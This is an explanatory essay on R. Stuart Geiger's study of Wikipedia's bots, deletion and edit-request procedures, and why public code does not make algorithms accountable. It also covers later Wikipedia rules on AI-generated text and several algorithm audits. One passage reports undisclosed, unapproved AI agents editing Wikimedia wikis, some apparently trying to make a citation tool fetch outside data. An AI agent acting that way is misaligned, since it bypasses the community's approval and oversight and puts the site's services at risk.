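# R. Stuart Geiger's "Beyond opening up the black box": Wikipedia's bots and the limits of algorithmic transparency

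## What did Geiger study, and which view of transparency did the article question?

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers write, and nearly anyone can edit most of its pages. The non-profit Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers and maintains the underlying software, but volunteers make most decisions about the encyclopedia's content. They have a great deal of automated help. Bots are programs that edit Wikipedia or do other tasks there without a person directing each action. They sort requests, repair errors and remove some vandalism. Other software speeds up work that a human editor has chosen to do.

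R. Stuart Geiger (2017), in *Beyond opening up the black box*, described what it is like to take part in Wikipedia alongside its bots. Geiger was then a researcher at the Berkeley Institute for Data Science in California and had edited Wikipedia for more than a decade. The study is an ethnography, in which the researcher learns how a group works by joining in its life over a long period. Anyone may read the code of the systems Geiger describes, yet newcomers struggle to understand them, let alone influence them. Algorithmic accountability means that affected people or their representatives can get answers about an algorithmic system and have it changed. Geiger concluded that research on it has to look at organisational culture as well as at hidden code.

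### Where the article came from

The article began as a chapter of Geiger's dissertation. In the blog post *New article about algorithmic systems in Wikipedia*, Geiger recalled revising it many times while trying to connect Wikipedia to wider debates about automated decisions. It appeared in the journal *Big Data & Society*, in a special theme on "Algorithms in Culture" that grew out of a conference at Berkeley in December 2016. Morgan Ames, Jason Oakes, Massimo Mazzotti, Marion Fourcade and Gretchen Gano edited the theme.

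In the theme's editorial, *Deconstructing the algorithmic sublime*, Ames (2018) gave the contributors a common target, the "algorithmic sublime". Ames meant the awe and terror that public talk about algorithms encourages, which leaves people thinking of them as black boxes with little hope of supervision. The contributors mostly responded by studying particular algorithms among the people who work with them. One studied a news agency and a criminal court, and two others studied the systems that monitor traffic and noise in Dublin. Wikipedia was a less obvious choice. By Geiger's account, researchers who worried about opaque algorithms had paid it very little attention, probably because so little of it is secret.

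### Secrecy as the problem, disclosure as the cure

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot. According to Christin's *The ethnographer and the algorithm* (2020), a common theme in social science is that algorithms are "profoundly opaque" and function as black boxes. The metaphor implies that somebody has closed the box and that the solution is to make them open it.

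The best-known statement of this view is *The Black Box Society*, by the law professor Frank Pasquale (2015). Pasquale wrote that credit raters, search engines and banks turn data about people into scores and rankings with serious consequences, while their methods stay hidden. A bad credit score may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the borrower will never learn exactly how the company calculated it. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google ranks websites in good faith or favours its own businesses, because they do not know how it ranks them. Pasquale concluded, "Greater openness is imperative".

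Pasquale distinguished three ways of keeping a black box closed. Real secrecy puts a barrier around information, as a password does. Legal secrecy obliges people who know something to keep quiet about it. Obfuscation is used when secrecy has already failed. For example, a firm that has to answer a request for information might hand over 30 million pages and leave the investigator to search them. Pasquale called the result opacity, which he defined as "remediable incomprehensibility". This is narrower than the everyday sense of the word because it covers only confusion that somebody could clear up. In Pasquale's examples, a company usually has a reason not to clear it up.

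Pasquale wrote repeatedly that transparency "is not enough", so it would be unfair to attribute to him the view that publishing code solves everything. He made this point above all about finance, where firms have responded to disclosure rules with even more complicated transactions. He saw disclosure as a step towards intelligibility, and he wanted regulators to limit complexity where firms use it to prevent understanding. He was more confident that secrecy caused most of the harm in the case of internet companies.

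Geiger questions a common assumption more than Pasquale's book, which the blog post recommends. Much scholarship and policy advocacy, Geiger wrote there, assumes that researchers are looking for some logic in the code that a company or state has hidden from them. Often they are right to look for it, and Geiger was a "huge fan" of attempts to audit search rankings, news feeds and the software that courts use in setting bail. But none of this resembled Geiger's own experience of working in places with so much open code and data that the problem was finding a way through it.

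### Burrell's three forms of opacity

Other researchers had already noticed that secrecy alone could not explain why algorithms are opaque. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three forms of opacity that people tended to confuse, and Geiger's argument starts from that list.

The first form of opacity is deliberate secrecy by a corporation or a state. A search company, for example, keeps its ranking method from competitors and from people who want to game it. Burrell's remedy is to open the code to scrutiny, through regulation if necessary. Where publishing the code in full would cause harm, an independent auditor could read it instead. Pasquale was mostly concerned with this kind of secrecy.

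The second form of opacity is technical illiteracy. If a bank published the program that scores loan applications, most applicants could not read it. Disclosure alone achieves little in this case, so Burrell proposed teaching more people how such programs work.

The last form of opacity remains even when a skilled reader has the code, because of how machine learning works at a useful scale. Burrell's examples include a spam filter, which learns from many past messages how much weight to give each word and classifies a new message by adding up the weights. A person who reads a fraudulent email recognises a familiar type of swindle, but the filter has no corresponding step, and a list of many small word weights is a poor explanation for a person. Burrell considered remedies including simpler models, testing a system's results instead of examining its workings, and keeping machine learning out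 of some critical uses.

Geiger adds a fourth to these three, the opacity of organisational culture. This is the difficulty of learning the culture of an institution that algorithmic systems support.

### Why study systems and not only code?

That addition makes sense only if an algorithm is more than its code. Geiger relies here on the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who gave a conference talk in 2013 about what it would mean to know an algorithm. According to Helmond's *Notes from #MIT8*, the communication scholar Nancy Baym remarked at the panel discussion that everyone kept talking about "the" algorithm as if it were one stable thing, when there might be 500 algorithms and 1,000 engineers behind it. Perhaps "algorithmic systems" was the better term.

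Seaver's paper used that term for "intricate, dynamic arrangements of people and code". He had been studying the people who develop music recommendation software. Outsiders saw something formal and rigid, but from inside he found engineers revising and negotiating all the time. His later paper, *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* (2018), cited Conway's Law, a saying among programmers that software takes the shape of the organisation that makes it.

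Geiger closely follows Seaver in defining an algorithmic system as encoded procedures together with the people, rules and routines through which a group uses them. Geiger adds that the procedures usually run on computers but don't have to, so written steps that volunteers carry out by hand can also be part of the system.

AnomieBot, one of the bots in the article, shows why the wider definition is useful. It lists certain requests for changes to articles, using relatively simple code that looks for a particular piece of text. Someone who read the code would learn what triggers the bot, but not why Wikipedians want such requests in one place, who is likely to look at the list, or what sort of request they tend to grant. Geiger points out that a version with an advanced neural network would be more technically complex, but those other matters would stay the same.

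Geiger also asks which people find algorithmic systems rigid and which find them negotiable, building on Seaver's finding that this depends on a person's position.

### Why Wikipedia is a useful test

A researcher who studies a company's algorithm from outside can rarely tell how much of the public's confusion comes from secrecy, because secrecy is always present. There is much less secrecy on Wikipedia. Geiger wrote in 2017 that almost all the code that keeps the site running and most of the data were open source, including the machine-learning classifiers that help editors tell good contributions from bad ones. The community's policies and procedures fill thousands of public pages. Developers argue about their designs on wikis, mailing lists and bug trackers where volunteers can respond, and the Foundation's paid staff often seek help from volunteers, since a non-profit has fewer resources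 than a large company.

Volunteers also decide which bots may run. An operator describes the proposed task on a public page, other editors comment, and a group of experienced volunteers approves or refuses it, usually after a trial. Geiger compares the bot policy to the policies on article content. After approval, the community still expects operators to respond to reasonable requests and complaints, and many of Wikipedia's internal disputes concern work delegated to bots.

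Ram-Bot, which began running in 2002, almost doubled the size of the encyclopedia by turning public census data into an article on every city and town in the United States. By 2017, thousands of bots and semi-automated tools operated across Wikipedia's language editions. On the English-language edition, 22 of the 25 most active accounts by number of edits were bots, and in July of that year bots made about 20% of all edits to articles. These figures are now dated, and they count edits regardless of size, so a bot that makes thousands of tiny repairs ranks above a person who rewrites a few long articles. But they show that anyone who edited much in those years worked alongside software. Geiger practiced the kind of openness the article discusses by taking the figures from a public database service and linking to the queries so readers could check them.

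If people still cannot navigate a system as open as Wikipedia, then openness is not sufficient. But Wikipedia's case cannot show how much disclosure would help at a bank or a search company with trade secrets and shareholders, because Wikipedia has neither.

### The fieldwork, and where Geiger stood

Geiger began editing Wikipedia as a volunteer in 2004 and began studying it formally as an ethnographer in 2008. Geiger started by asking why an article on a topic such as evolution or the US Civil War presents it in one way rather than any of the many others people could imagine. Geiger spent thousands of hours on articles, discussions and policies, interviewed other Wikipedians, studied archives on the history of the site's governance and software, and did computational analysis. Geiger also attended dozens of meetups, conferences and programming events, and spent three months as an intern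 at the Wikimedia Foundation.

As part of the fieldwork, Geiger proposed, built and ran a bot, and helped other developers redesign theirs. So Geiger made the argument that code is not enough as someone who could read the code.

The article's two main episodes, one about a request to correct a Wikipedia article and one about a deleted page, are autoethnography, a method in which researchers treat their own experience as evidence and examine it as they would anyone else's. The method suits the subject because much of what a veteran editor knows has become habit, and an interviewer may not think to ask about it. Geiger presents each episode as a vignette, a short, detailed account that shows how a practice works.

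An obvious weakness of the method is that the article is largely about what newcomers find difficult, but its narrator had not been a newcomer for over ten years. Geiger answers that the episodes are typical, that such things happen hundreds of times a month, and that they echo stories from interviews with newcomers and veterans. This is good reason to believe the difficulties exist, but it gives no estimate of how many people face them or how many give up as a result, and two vignettes could not provide one. First-person evidence from Wikipedia has one advantage over most ethnography, because the site keeps public, dated records of much of what people do there.

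Geiger also declared a connection to the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia, which had employed Geiger as a summer research intern in 2011 and as a research consultant from 2011 to 2012. The article extends ideas from that period. The Foundation did not pay for the study, though Geiger used its free computing services for researchers. Grants from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation helped to fund the work. Such ties could make an author lenient, and Geiger plainly admires Wikipedia. The article presents the site's open approval of bots as a model that other platforms should examine closely. This admiration gives some weight to the article's criticism, because Geiger had reason to want openness to be enough.

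## How do people and bots handle an edit request and a deletion?

Geiger opens the paper with a professor who wanted to change some phrases in the Wikipedia article about them that were accurate but awkwardly worded. The professor knew how to check the revision history to see who had added the phrases and when, and knew that Wikipedia's rules might make it unwise to edit the article themselves. They did not know the proper way to get it changed, so they emailed Geiger.

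The professor is a composite of several people who had articles about themselves or their organisations, found the procedure difficult, and came to Geiger for help. Geiger also changed some details. The account is good evidence of how the procedure works and how outsiders react to it, but nobody can look up this request in Wikipedia's records.

### From the talk page to the archive

Geiger does not edit for other people, preferring to teach them how, and sent the professor a long, enthusiastic reply. The professor was free to edit the article, but because they had a conflict of interest, the best practice was to have at least one experienced volunteer approve the change first.

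To get that approval, the professor would register an account that identified them, because Wikipedians prefer people to declare such interests openly. Then they would go to the article's talk page, where editors discuss the article, and post a message that explained the problem and suggested new wording. On a quiet talk page it might be weeks before anyone came across the message. So at the top the professor also had to type {{request edit}}. This is a template, a short code in double braces that displays prewritten text on a wiki page and that bots can detect. (Later in the article Geiger writes it as {{edit request}}. A newcomer would have to find out whether both work.)

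The template flagged the request for AnomieBot, which scanned new talk page messages almost as soon as people posted them. Within minutes, when its script next ran on servers in Ashburn, Virginia, the bot would add a summary of the request to a central list. The entry would include the date and whether an administrator, a volunteer with extra powers, had restricted editing of the article. On 19 May 2015 the list had 87 requests, including ones about LinkedIn, Tipper Gore and a battle in Iraq.

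A human volunteer then had to decide on the request. Some volunteers spend much of their time on conflict-of-interest requests, and Geiger expected one of them to pick this one up and probably agree with it. That volunteer might make the change or tell the professor to go ahead. A volunteer who disagreed would explain why, and might discuss it at more length with the professor on the talk page. In either case, the volunteer should leave a slightly different template to record the decision, and AnomieBot would then take the request off the list and archive it.

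The professor lost interest as soon as they heard how much effort this would take. They had written many kinds of reference works and only wanted some say in how this one described them. Geiger had hoped they would find the process fascinating and perhaps stay to edit articles in their own field. No part of the system had failed, but AnomieBot had no request to list because the professor never typed the template.

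### The deletion of saveMLAK

The article's other main episode happened to Geiger, on a known date, and Geiger gives the times to the minute.

On the morning of 9 August 2013, Geiger attended the opening of Wikimania, the annual conference for people active in Wikipedia and its sister projects, in an auditorium at Hong Kong Polytechnic University. The keynote speaker was Makoto Okamoto, who had founded saveMLAK, a wiki for coordinating responses to the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Tohoku, Japan. Geiger found no article about saveMLAK on the English-language Wikipedia, so he created a very short one at 9:43, hoping that others would expand it during the talk. Someone else in the audience did so three minutes later.

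At 9:47 Geiger was about to add a box of basic facts to the saveMLAK page when a large red notice appeared on it. An editor had nominated the page for speedy deletion, Wikipedia's procedure for deleting pages that meet set criteria without a long discussion. Anyone can nominate a page by typing a template, in this case {{db-web}}, but this editor had used Twinkle, a semi-automated browser extension for approved users. With Twinkle, the editor decides to nominate a page and chooses a reason from a menu, and the software inserts the template and can also notify the page's creator. A few seconds later Geiger received a prewritten message with the editor's signature.

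Geiger responded with another template, {{hangon}}, which asked administrators to wait because the creator was still working on the page. But when Geiger clicked "submit" at 9:48, an error message appeared. An administrator had already deleted the article, about five minutes after its creation.

Geiger did not use the link below the error message to start the article again. Another editor would probably have tagged the new version too, and an administrator might have "salted" the page, preventing anyone but administrators from recreating it. Editors normally go to Deletion Review, where they write up a case and wait for an administrator to deal with it. Geiger instead posted about the deletion on Twitter, using the conference hashtag. One of the many administrators in the audience saw the tweet and restored the article at 9:51.

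Another person at the conference notified the administrator who had deleted the article, as a courtesy, and a polite discussion followed. The administrator maintained that the deletion had been within the rules, but accepted that new articles should perhaps be given a little more time before anyone deletes them. Geiger replied that the administrator could nominate the article for a full discussion if it still seemed underdeveloped in a few hours.

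### Who may delete a page, and who may object?

The editor had nominated saveMLAK under criterion A7, the ground for most speedy deletions. In the April 2024 version of Wikipedia's criteria, A7 covers articles about people, individual animals, organisations, web content or events that do not indicate why their subject is important or significant. Any credible claim of importance is enough to prevent deletion under A7, even without a source, and even if the subject would not qualify for an article. A sentence about the wiki's role after the earthquake would probably be enough. A7 does not cover books, software or schools, because editors have repeatedly failed to agree on extending it to them.

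An administrator's account can delete any page at any time, so the limits on deletion have to come from rules. Geiger describes a "four eyes" principle, under which an administrator may use speedy deletion only after another editor has independently judged the page and tagged it. Stopping a speedy deletion also takes two people. The page's creator is presumed to want to keep it and already counts as one of them, so the creator may not remove the tag and risks a temporary block for doing so repeatedly. Anyone else may remove the tag without giving a reason, and administrators should then leave the page alone. People who still want the page deleted can take it to Articles for Deletion, where editors discuss it for seven days.

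The 2024 policy largely matches Geiger's account of removing tags, with exceptions for a few criteria, but its opening is looser than the four-eyes principle. It says administrators may delete qualifying pages "at their discretion" and anyone may request deletion by tagging a page, but it does not indicate that an administrator must wait for a tag. Either the wording has changed since Geiger's fieldwork or the principle was partly a custom among administrators. If it was a custom, a newcomer who read the policy carefully could still misjudge what an administrator was likely to do.

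### From a value to a rule to software

The two procedures grew out of different concerns. Edit requests reflect a belief that articles should be neutral and that people are poor judges of articles about themselves. Someone with a conflict of interest is therefore expected to ask another editor to decide. The template, the bot and the list make sure another editor learns of the request. Requests are rarely urgent, because an awkward phrase can usually stay up for another week without much harm. Most do not need an administrator, and by 2017 a single bot had supported the process for years.

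Wikipedians created and formalised speedy deletion between 2004 and 2006 to remove poor pages faster than a seven-day discussion allowed. Outsiders often ridiculed the site at the time, and Wikipedians disagreed about how far speedy deletion should go. By January 2005, three new criteria had passed a vote and Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, had approved them as policy, according to *Speedy deletion expanded* (2005), a report in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost. Voters had generally rejected criteria that seemed subjective. A proposal to allow speedy deletion of "obvious vanity articles" failed with 44% support, although the later A7 criterion covers some of the same articles.

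The stakes are higher in speedy deletion because a whole article disappears and only an administrator can bring it back. Speedy deletion also involves many more cases and much more complicated rules. Volunteers built more software to handle this, and Geiger counted 39 bots that had helped with the deletion process at various times over ten years. Knowing one procedure is little help with the other. Geiger compares the difference to expecting someone who has learned to apply for a driver's licence to defend themselves in a criminal trial.

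Templates connect the rules to the software. Geiger borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that saying certain words, such as "I promise", performs an act. Typing {{db-web}} at the top of an article similarly nominates it for deletion, as well as displaying an argument for deleting it. Bots then copy the nomination to the lists that administrators check.

But the software carries out only part of each rule. Geiger could have removed the tag from saveMLAK; the only obstacles were the prohibition and the threat of a block. No program forced the administrator to wait until the article was longer.

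### What Geiger knew, and what was luck

When the red notice appeared, Geiger knew what to do at once and realised that there might be only seconds to do it. A newcomer would probably have lacked most of this knowledge:

- Geiger recognised the notice without reading it, after seeing it thousands of times and helping to rewrite a related template.
- The creator of a page must not remove the tag, but could add {{hangon}} in the proper place.
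- Most of the popular tools that administrators used for deletions would display the {{hangon}} message. Using it correctly would also mark Geiger as someone who knew the process and deserved more leeway than most people whose articles they were deleting.
- Recreating the article straight away would probably make matters worse.
- Any administrator can reverse a speedy deletion without much justification. If editors had deleted the article after a full discussion, it would have had to go through Deletion Review first.

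Much of this expertise made no difference to the outcome. The {{hangon}} tag came too late. The article was restored within three minutes because Geiger was in an audience of about a thousand people, hundreds of them administrators, at a talk about the subject of the deleted page. At home, even a veteran like Geiger would probably have had to go through Deletion Review and wait. A newcomer in that auditorium might have done almost as well by complaining to the person in the next seat.

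Geiger knew to ask for the article's restoration and knew that one administrator would be enough. Nor was it purely by chance that a long-standing Wikipedian was at Wikimania. Still, the speed of the restoration is weak evidence of what expertise can do by itself.

### How the rules have changed

The creator of a page no longer needs to know about {{hangon}}. By April 2024 the speedy deletion notice included a button marked "Contest this speedy deletion", which opens the talk page with a space for the creator's reasons. According to *What to do if your article gets tagged for speedy deletion*, a Wikipedia advice page, the creator clicks the button, replaces the words "(your reason here)" and saves. An administrator who finds the reason good enough will allow time to improve the article.

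The 2024 policy also asks administrators not to delete an incomplete-looking page too soon after its creation, which is roughly what the administrator conceded in 2013. The rule is stricter for articles with no context or no content, which editors should not even tag in the first few minutes. A7 has no such clause, so an editor could still use it to tag a four-minute-old article like saveMLAK, and the button doesn't help once the page is gone.

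According to Wikipedia's essay on deletion and deletionism, as it stood in May 2024, any user "with a fully activated account" can create a page, which suggests a further step after registration. Essays contain editors' opinions and have no official force, so this is weak evidence for the exact rule.

The biggest changes concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In August 2025 editors adopted a new speedy deletion criterion, G15, for pages that a language model generated and no person reviewed. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, one editor argued that because people can now produce bogus content quickly, Wikipedia needs a way to delete it just as quickly. Wikipedians had argued for fast deletion on much the same grounds twenty years earlier.

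According to Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing, G15 is limited to the three signs that are hardest to dispute, so a suspicion that a chatbot wrote the page is not enough. One is text that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". The other two involve citations. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the examples of papers that do not exist and beetle research cited in computer science articles.

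On 24 November 2025, Wikipedia editors adopted a guideline, quoted in Willison (2025), against using language models to generate new articles from scratch. Many of them regarded it as a placeholder, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). More than 40 editors discussed a stronger version, and the great majority supported it. Editors accepted it on 20 March 2026. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reported that problems with AI-generated text were overwhelming them at the time.

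The word "ban" slightly overstates the new rule. Under Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, editors may not use a model to generate or rewrite article content. They may use its suggestions to refine their own writing if they review them and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use it to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted a slightly later version, which narrowed "refinements" to "basic copyedits". Some people naturally write a little like a chatbot, so sanctioning an editor requires more evidence than writing style.

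These rules have led to more software and templates. Since September 2026, the English-language edition's visual editor has warned people who paste in text with metadata from a major chatbot. If an editor has an established history of AI use, Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content allows other people to undo that editor's changes without reviewing them. They may also nominate pages that are mostly that editor's work for a special kind of deletion. To object, according to the same page, a person has to review the content, fix any problems and then remove the deletion template. A page's creator can be blocked for removing a speedy deletion tag.

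### Agents that nobody had approved

On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation published a statement by Selena Deckelmann about edits to its wikis by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. The Foundation believes that OpenAI ran the agents. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, noted that nobody had followed the rules on disclosing bots and getting them approved.

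According to the extracts in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), almost all of the agents' edits were tests, and none were on pages that general readers would see. But the Foundation called some of them "potentially malicious" because they seemed intended to make a citation tool fetch data from other websites. It found no evidence that its systems or data had been compromised, although heavy traffic from the agents may have contributed to a partial outage of one service in May. Volunteers who object to something AnomieBot does can raise it with the person who runs it, whereas the Foundation had to investigate before it could name a probable operator for these agents.

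## Why might a system with public code stay closed to newcomers?

Anyone may complain to the person who runs AnomieBot, but first they have to know that AnomieBot exists. The professor learned of it only by emailing a veteran editor. Geiger built an argument on gaps of this kind, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The code of Wikipedia's systems is public, and so are the rules that the systems support.
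2. Newcomers still struggle to use these systems or to contest what happens through them.
3. Veterans do better because they are familiar with the organisation. They have no better access to the code than newcomers have.
4. Disclosure alone therefore doesn't make a system accountable to everyone it affects.

Published criticism of the article is hard to find. Objections below without a named source are my own.

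### How public are the rules?

Wikipedia's rules are only partly public. The site publishes its policies, but some of what Geiger knew was custom. Geiger's hope that a correctly placed {{hangon}} would earn some leeway, for example, came from years of watching how administrators judge people.

In the blog post about the article, Geiger cites Jo Freeman's essay *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, in which Freeman argued that written rules can be more inclusive than unwritten ones because newcomers can look them up. People learn unwritten rules from a friend on the inside or by being punished for breaking them. Geiger adds that written rules can also pile up until they are just as hard to navigate. Wikipedia has both problems, so writing down the remaining customs would give newcomers even more rules to navigate.

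An "overwhelming majority" of the people Geiger tried to teach eventually gave up, frustrated by the social and technical learning involved, though this is Geiger's impression rather than a count. People who ask for help may find editing harder than most, but these people also had a veteran willing to teach them, which most newcomers don't.

### The second digital divide

Veterans and newcomers have the same access to the code, so access can't explain why Geiger got further than the professor. Geiger compares this to work by the sociologist Eszter Hargittai. Early research on the "digital divide" mostly covered who had access to the internet. In *Second-Level Digital Divide* (2002), she argued that as more people went online, researchers should also study how well people could use it.

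In 2001 Hargittai recruited a random sample of 54 internet users from suburban New Jersey, sat each of them at a computer with a fast connection, and asked them to find five things online, with no time limit. Half of them found all five. Nearly everyone (94%) found tax forms, but only 61% found a site that compared presidential candidates' views on abortion. The people who found everything took anywhere from about two and a half minutes to about thirty. More experienced internet users tended to do better, and older people tended to do worse.

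Geiger compares publishing code to giving people an internet connection, because they still need the skill and confidence to use it. The analogy is sound in one important respect, since Hargittai also gave everyone the same access and found large differences in skill. But Hargittai set everyone the same tasks and timed them, and Geiger has no such measurements. Knowing how to search the web is also useful almost anywhere, while knowing how to contest a speedy deletion is useful almost only on Wikipedia, so general computer education would do little to teach it.

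### A programmer who is new to Wikipedia

The comparison between Geiger and the professor has a weakness, because Geiger could also program. If programming skill made the difference, the opacity of organisational culture might just be another name for technical illiteracy, the second item on Burrell's list.

A skilled programmer who has never edited Wikipedia is a better test case. Suppose she finds an awkward sentence in the article about her company and reads AnomieBot's code. She would learn exactly what to type to get her request onto the list, which the professor didn't know, but she wouldn't learn that editors expect her to disclose her connection to the company.

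Suppose a programmer who is new to Wikipedia creates a page, and someone nominates it for speedy deletion. She could learn from Twinkle's code how the notice got there, but not that any administrator can reverse the deletion, or that recreating the page will probably make things worse. Her training might even mislead her, because the software would let her remove the notice from her own page, and a programmer could easily assume that what the software permits is allowed.

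A veteran who can't program would handle both situations comfortably. So a person can have trouble with either of the two kinds of opacity alone. Geiger also says in the blog post that knowing how to code "in the abstract" isn't enough, because Wikipedia's culture differs from that of other large open-source projects.

The two overlap in practice, since some people will find a template's double braces off-putting for the reason Burrell gave. They are still worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. An hour with a patient veteran might help the programmer, who would gain nothing from a programming course.

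### Bots or bureaucracy?

Perhaps the professor's problem was bureaucracy, and the bot was incidental. Courts and hospitals are also hard for outsiders to navigate, and were long before they had computers. Geiger concedes much of this, saying that bots are not necessarily difficult to deal with in themselves, but that they support more complex kinds of governance, which are difficult for newcomers.

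If so, automation is still partly responsible, because it makes complicated procedures easy to run. Without AnomieBot, volunteers would have to keep the list of requests by hand, and might not bother. The professor could then have just left a message on the talk page, which would have been easier but much less likely to get an answer.

Automation can also make decisions harder to question. Some bot developers told Geiger that their bots ran so smoothly that other editors might not realise a bot was involved, and people are unlikely to question a step they don't know about. It can also leave little time to object. When the red notice appeared on the saveMLAK page, Geiger had about a minute to do so. People decided to nominate and delete the page, but software helped them act quickly, which made the right to object less useful.

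Two episodes aren't enough to tell how much of the trouble comes from the bots and how much from the rules. That would require comparing similar procedures with and without automation. The answer makes little difference to Geiger's claim about disclosure, since people don't learn the rules from published code either way. It matters more for helping newcomers, because better bots won't help much if the rules are the main problem.

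Geiger does not want to remove every barrier. In the blog post, Geiger credits Wikipedia's norms, procedures and tools with helping make the site one of the most widely consulted sources of knowledge.

### A news feed developed in public

Geiger also offers a thought experiment about Facebook's news feed, the posts that the site selects for each user. If Facebook's employees did all their work on it in a public code repository, with a public place to report problems, as Wikipedia has, what kinds of people would have the time, expertise, inclination and confidence to get involved?

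If Facebook published its code, presumably few of its users would read it. Some programmers, academics and journalists would, as would spammers who wanted more people to see their posts. But a few readers could do a lot of good. If the code hid posts about a strike, one reporter could tell everybody else. The thought experiment also leaves out who has power over the system. Wikipedia's volunteers decide whether a bot may run, whereas Facebook could read every complaint and change nothing.

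A real news feed depends on machine learning, while AnomieBot looks for a piece of text. (Wikipedia also has machine-learned systems, such as the edit-scoring service ORES, but neither episode involves one.) A single open system that people still can't use is enough to show that openness isn't always sufficient. But the difference between the systems limits what else we can conclude, since culture may be the main obstacle on Wikipedia and a minor one at a company where secrecy and complicated models get in the way first.

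Machine learning might also reduce some of the veterans' advantage. Geiger knew what a template would do because it does the same thing every time. If a classifier picked out the edit requests and its developers kept retraining it, experience would be a less reliable guide to its behavior.

### Can experts look on everyone's behalf?

If competent people inspect a system and can get it changed, it may not matter that the professor never reads the code. Most people can't read a company's accounts, so they rely on accountants, regulators and journalists, and it isn't obvious why algorithms should be different. This objection to Geiger's conclusion has some force, and the episodes partly support it. The professor found an expert to ask, and an administrator who saw Geiger's tweet restored saveMLAK.

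Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argued that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, meaning people who are able and willing to question it. One of their examples is the 2050 Calculator, the British government's open-source model of energy use and emissions. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people became less inclined to dispute the results because the model was open. This is only the developers' impression of one model, but it is troubling because people seem to have trusted the model for being open without checking it much.

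Experts can also fail to understand or question parts of a model. Kemper and Kolkman quote a developer of Pensim2, a British pensions model, who knew how its spreadsheets applied certain parameters but had "no idea" where the parameters came from. The US Congressional Budget Office, which reviewed Pensim2, was well placed to do so because it used a similar kind of model, but this also made it unlikely to ask whether that kind of model was a good idea.

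Wikipedia already has a critical audience for its bots, which complicates the case for one. Volunteers argue about bots in public and can get them changed. But these are often the same people who write the rules and delete the pages, and the procedures have become second nature to them. Veterans can hold a bot's operator to account when the bot bothers them, but they may not notice what bothers a newcomer.

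The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* argues that technical methods of making algorithms transparent are essential but can't replace transparency law, because they don't extend the democratic participation that freedom-of-information law was meant to support.

### What four audits settled

Geiger's article is fully compatible with expert inspection, and Geiger already supported audits when it was published. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) later examined what happened when people tried to audit four proprietary systems.

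In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's "Gender Shades" tested three commercial systems that classified faces as female or male. The systems were very accurate for lighter-skinned men and much less so for darker-skinned women. Microsoft and IBM accepted the results and promised to improve. Two years later, a follow-up audit found no significant differences by gender or skin colour in the same systems. By then critics were asking whether the police should use face recognition at all, a question that better accuracy doesn't settle.

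American judges see risk scores from a program called COMPAS when they decide whether to hold a defendant in jail before trial. ProPublica, a news organisation, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. It found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that this was the wrong measure, because a given score meant about the same chance of re-arrest whatever the defendant's race.

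Both could be right, as some invented figures show. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those with a high score and 20% of those with a low score are re-arrested. If 50 people in the first group are re-arrested, the program must have given 75 people high scores, including 30 of the 50 who were not re-arrested, an error rate of 60%. If 30 people in the second group are re-arrested, it must have given 25 people high scores, including 10 of the 70 who were not re-arrested, an error rate of 14%. A high score means the same chance of re-arrest in both groups, but people who are not re-arrested are much more likely to have been given one in the first group. Mathematics can't determine which kind of equality a court should want, or whether arrest records reflect crime or policing.

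**Pymetrics** screens job candidates with games. It let a team led by computer scientist Christo Wilson examine its source code, documentation and internal data. Among other things, the auditors checked whether the company correctly applied the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from American employment regulators. If 10% of men pass a test, for example, at least 8% of women should. Pymetrics passed, but the audit didn't cover whether the games were a sensible way to choose employees, or whether the system disadvantaged narrower groups such as Black women. Pymetrics staff co-authored the published results, and other researchers disputed the audit's independence.

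ShotSpotter puts microphones in neighbourhoods to detect gunshots and alert the police. The company has publicly claimed 97% accuracy, although one city's contract guaranteed only 80%. It offered the American Civil Liberties Union a confidential look at its source code but not at its data. The ACLU declined, partly for lack of resources and partly because code without data wouldn't settle the question. In 2021 the MacArthur Justice Center used police records and found that 86% of responses to alerts over 21 months ended with no reported crime. According to a report that ShotSpotter commissioned, those records were incomplete.

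The Pymetrics case is the most useful test of Geiger's earlier argument. The company was nothing like Wikipedia, and the dispute continued even though the auditors had the code and the skill to read it. The ShotSpotter case is evidence against the argument, since access to the company's data might have answered many questions.

To explain why the disputes went on, Geiger and colleagues borrow a distinction from the sociologist Bruno Latour. A "matter of fact" is a specific question that evidence can settle. With a "matter of concern", people also disagree about what the question is. In their example, statisticians can test whether a coin is biased or whether the person tossing it cheats, but no number of tosses will show whether tossing a coin is a fair way to decide the issue.

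The paper is slightly inconsistent about the results. It describes all four audits as failing to resolve an issue for the people involved, but in a table it counts Gender Shades as having "worked" because the auditors found a bias that was gone within two years. The table is fairer, since the auditors answered a narrow question and the products improved, even though the argument about policing continued.

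The paper also judges each audit by whether it built the public's capacity to hold institutions accountable. By this standard, three audits succeeded and COMPAS partly did. The standard seems too easy to meet, since ShotSpotter passes because its secrecy motivated activists. By that reasoning, almost any failed audit could count as a success if it made enough people angry.

### Could this become an excuse for secrecy?

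A company that wants to keep its code secret might argue that there is no point in publishing it if hardly anyone reads published code and audits don't settle the argument. A lobbyist could quote the statement in Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope".

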